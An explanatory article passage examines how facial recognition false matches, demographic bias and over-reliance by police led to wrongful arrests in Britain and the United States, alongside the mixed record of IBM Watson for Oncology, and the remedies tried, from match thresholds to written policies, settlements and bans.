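A matcher that seems almost perfect will therefore return a false match in most searches for a person who isn't in the gallery. For a gallery of 19 million images, about the size of the British police's, the false-match rate would have to be about one in 1.9 billion comparisons to reduce that chance to 1 percent.

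A recent British test follows this rule closely. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested Corsight software that scans passers-by against a watchlist. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the software wrongly flagged one person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. False alerts fell in proportion to the length of the list, so both results work out at about one false match in 103 million comparisons.

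The formula assumes that the police use a threshold. For investigations, NIST also tests a setting with the threshold at zero, where the software returns the most similar faces in the gallery. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, everyone on the list is the wrong person. That is acceptable for a detective who wants a list of people to rule out, but dangerous for one who assumes that the culprit must be on it. A bigger gallery also contains closer lookalikes, so the wrong person at the top of the list may well fool a human reviewer too.

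### What British tests found

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an NPL test reports that when the right person was in the database, the facial recognition software found that person in over 99 percent of searches. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

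A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives the false-positive rates at a lower setting as 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects, with Black women faring particularly badly. The rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects.

The implications for an investigator depend on how often the culprit is in the database. This rough calculation assumes that a search finds the culprit 99 percent of the time when they are in the database. The table shows what share of seemingly successful searches point only to the wrong people.

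| False-positive rate | If half of those sought are in the database | If a tenth are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (white subjects) | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 4% (Asian subjects) | 4% | 27% |
| 5.5% (Black subjects) | 5% | 33% |

If an officer has learned from experience with one group of suspects that facial recognition matches are nearly always right, the officer may be badly wrong about matches for another group.

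Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the British data regulator, complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told her office about the bias despite regular meetings. The Home Office has bought a replacement from IDEMIA and reports in a companion summary that NPL found settings at which the replacement is highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups.

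Live systems, which scan crowds in real time, have had very few false alerts. POST, the British Parliament's science advice office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. These systems compare faces with a short watchlist at a fairly high threshold. The high threshold makes them miss more people who are on the watchlist, and laboratory tests can understate how many. NPL found that Corsight's software recognised 89 percent of people on the watchlist, but when University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past Essex Police's cameras, it recognised 50.7 percent.

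A system can produce few false alerts and still not be useful. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

### Robert Williams and those who came after

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches. A facial recognition search had linked a frame from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the video, but had not seen the theft, then picked him out of a set of photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that the lawsuit alleged the detective left important facts out of his warrant request and the city had neither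 a policy on the technology nor training in its dangers. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) includes the complaint that the police "thought this was some type of magic".

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Its police officers may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up held straight after a search.

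His case was one of several. In the ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on false matches. By June 2026, Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported "at least 15". The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives only nine as of March 2026. All these counts are minimums, because nobody keeps an official register and police often do not have to disclose that they ran a search. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose 2024 arrest in Kentucky is now the subject of a lawsuit, is not among the ACLU's 14.

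Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the NIST and NPL findings. However, the number of cases is small, and differences in whom the police search for could produce the same pattern.

### How a lead became an identification

The arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida shows how little evidence a facial recognition match may be based on. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes the case, mostly from his lawsuit. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Instead of taking a copy of the security video, an officer photographed the screen with his phone. A search using those photographs returned Dillon's name with, according to the police report, 93 percent confidence. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer. The suspect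 had also been collecting an order placed in advance, which should have left payment records, but the lawsuit claims that the police never asked for them. Prosecutors dropped the charge after Dillon's lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work that day.

A facial recognition score like 93 percent measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. In a gallery of tens of millions, the best match for a blurred picture can score highly even when it shows the wrong person.

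Line-ups often compound the software's mistake. Yu and Wessler say that at least seven of the wrongful arrests followed a line-up built around a match. The software matches an innocent person because he resembles the culprit, and the police then place his photograph among those of people who resemble the culprit less. The witness picks him because of the same resemblance, so the match and the identification are closer to one piece of evidence than two, though a detective may count them separately.

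Investigators can also pass on a match without the warning that it is only a lead. A bank investigator emailed a picture of someone who had committed fraud at branches in Maryland to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified her, but police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

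Some officers trusted the match over better evidence. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that he had conspired with someone at the state's vehicle licensing department. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

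None of this shows how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. British police forces alone request more than 300,000 searches of recorded images a year, and most searches anywhere lead to no arrest. The British police inspectorate carried out a national inspection in 2026 but could not establish whether bias in the database's software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. However, the campaign group Big Brother Watch names a man whom police held for nine hours after a match.

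### Toronto

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of its first televised game in 2011. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

*Jeopardy!* contestants have to answer the final clue however unsure they are. Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 14 percent, with Chicago close behind at 11. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with confidence that low, and it had bet just $947. The answer was absurd, but the low confidence figure correctly marked it as doubtful, as Watson's designers intended.

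Conitzer (2018), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Do Everything That We Can?*, discusses Watson's Toronto answer alongside a mistake by facial recognition software. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed spectacle frames that made the software identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. Conitzer argues that such systems often pick up statistical patterns that people don't use, and that these work very well until the input changes in some way. A patient can't spot a bad chemotherapy recommendation the way a quiz audience can spot Watson's mistake from knowing that Toronto is in Canada.

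### Watson for Oncology

IBM moved Watson into medicine soon after the quiz. It built Watson for Oncology with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold the software to hospitals in several countries. A doctor entered details of a patient's cancer, and the software labeled each possible treatment "recommended," "for consideration," or "not recommended."

Recommending cancer treatments was a much harder job than it looked. For *Jeopardy!*, engineers could check Watson's answers and confidence figures against thousands of past clues with known answers. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of known answers, since two good specialists may disagree and the result of a treatment can take years to appear. Watson for Oncology instead learned the preferences of the New York doctors, largely from "synthetic" cases, which described patients those doctors had made up.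 This method lets experts cover situations that are rare in hospital records and keep the advice up to date as drugs change, but it also means that the software reproduced one hospital's judgement of hypothetical cases.

Researchers then compared its advice with the decisions of doctors elsewhere. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Annals of Oncology*, studied 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, and reported 93 percent agreement. The figure counts treatments that the software listed as either "recommended" or "for consideration". It was 73 percent at first. The hospital's panel then reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with the software, without knowing the software's advice, to allow for treatments that had become available since the original decisions. Because the panel reviewed only the disagreements, agreement could rise but not fall.

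Won-Suk Lee and colleagues (2018) found less agreement at a South Korean hospital, where the doctors' choice for colon cancer was among the software's recommended treatments in about 49 percent of cases. At a hospital in China, Na Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that agreement ranged from 96 percent for ovarian cancer to 12 percent for stomach cancer. Stomach cancer is much more common in China than in the United States, and doctors in the two countries use different drugs for it. The software was trained on the practices of a New York hospital, but the doctors it was advising had good reasons to treat patients differently.

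All three studies measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. That is weak evidence that Watson was right, since the doctors may be wrong when the two disagree and both may be wrong when they agree. None of the studies tested whether patients lived longer because a hospital used Watson.

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on a small number of synthetic cases. In one example, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer was already bleeding badly, and the software suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from testing and did not involve a real patient.

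The slides are important evidence, since IBM had little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults in private. But they come to us through a journalist's account, without the methods or full set of cases that a scientific paper would have to give. Neither STAT's report nor the agreement studies established that Watson for Oncology had harmed a patient, partly because doctors made the final decisions and partly because nobody seems to have looked systematically. Harm from a second-best cancer treatment is also harder to notice than a wrongful arrest.

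Doctors were probably best able to catch the software's mistakes in the hospitals that needed it least. A specialist panel like the one in Bengaluru could tell when a recommendation was odd. A small hospital without a specialist in the patient's cancer had more to gain from expert advice, but was less able to notice bad advice.

### The Houston audit and the sale

People often confuse the failure of Watson for Oncology with a separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. MD Anderson began working with IBM in 2012 on its own advisory tool, starting with leukaemia. Auditors from the University of Texas reported that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the tool by late 2016 without putting it into ordinary clinical use. They criticised how the hospital had awarded and paid for the contracts, and noted that the tool did not work with its new patient-records system. They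 said they were not judging the science or how well the system worked, so their report is good evidence that the project was badly run but not that Watson gave dangerous advice.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Press reports put the price at a little over $1 billion, after IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies to build the business. The sale shows that the business disappointed IBM, but not whether its products were safe for patients, since safety doesn't determine whether a product makes money. IBM kept the Watson name and uses it in watsonx.

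### Raising the threshold

After NPL found the bias in 2024, British police tried the simplest remedy for false matches, which was to raise the database's match threshold. This reduced both false and correct matches. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police lowered the threshold again later in the same month that police chiefs heard about the change. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects.

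The higher threshold worked, but it lasted only a few weeks. The forces could see that they were losing leads, while the people it would have protected did not know they needed protection.

A threshold is also meaningful only for the software it belongs to. Essex Police announced that it would use "0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly, but that number came from NPL's test of a different company's product. Corsight's software, which Essex was using, had an operating threshold of 55.

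### Written limits

Nearly every police force with a facial recognition policy tells officers that a match is only a lead. Orlando's policy includes this warning in detail (Right on Crime, *When technology gets it wrong*), but Orlando police still arrested Beau Burgess after a facial recognition search and a line-up. The police department in Osorio's case had a similar rule. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over bank thefts in Fargo, says in her lawsuit that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota did too (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

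These cases show that a written rule can fail, but not how often one works, because an officer who reads the policy, checks an alibi and drops a suspect does not make the news.

Surveys and inspections give a fairer but not very encouraging picture. The British Home Office surveyed 779 users of the police database in 2026. About a third did not know that a match is not legal evidence of identity, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. According to the police inspectorate HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate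 action.

Auditing of police searches has been no better. National rules require each force to audit 1 percent of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 12 audited at least that much, while 22 submitted incomplete figures or none.

### Evidence before arrest

Detroit's settlement goes further than a warning by requiring police to have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. This deals with the problem of counting one resemblance twice. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the agreement also requires training and an audit of past cases, and the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says a federal court can enforce it for four years. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

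Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, and the number dropped markedly in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Part of the decline came before the settlement, so the new rules cannot explain all of it.

The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest after February 2023, but it is too early to credit the rules. The list has three Detroit arrests from the five and a half years before the settlement. At that rate, we would expect about one in the two years after it, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in three even if nothing had changed. Cases also surface late, as with Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest, which became widely known only in 2026.

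Courts may spread the requirement. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's case against the detective who had him arrested. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects police from such lawsuits, though Osorio still has to prove his case. A detective who might have to defend an arrest personally has a stronger reason to check an alibi than one who has only read a policy.

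Hospitals can do something similar by testing a system on their own past patients before relying on it. The studies in India, South Korea and China took roughly this approach, and the stomach-cancer result would have been a warning to any hospital in China considering buying the software for that disease.

### Bans

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions forbid their police to use facial recognition at all. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

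A ban on facial recognition, if obeyed, prevents correct matches as well as false ones. It removes leads in cases where police have no others, and unless lawmakers write in exceptions, it also stops uses that few people object to, such as identifying a body. There seems to be no good study of whether the city bans have reduced wrongful arrests or left more crimes unsolved. The whole country has so few known wrongful arrests from facial recognition that a comparison between cities would have little data to use.

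Police can also get around local bans by having others run searches for them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both had restrictions, had asked other agencies to do so. Fargo's police used software licensed to the neighbouring force in West Fargo to identify Lipps, and the search that led to Kimberlee Williams being jailed came from an unknown member of an email list. A local ban on buying the software would not have prevented either search.
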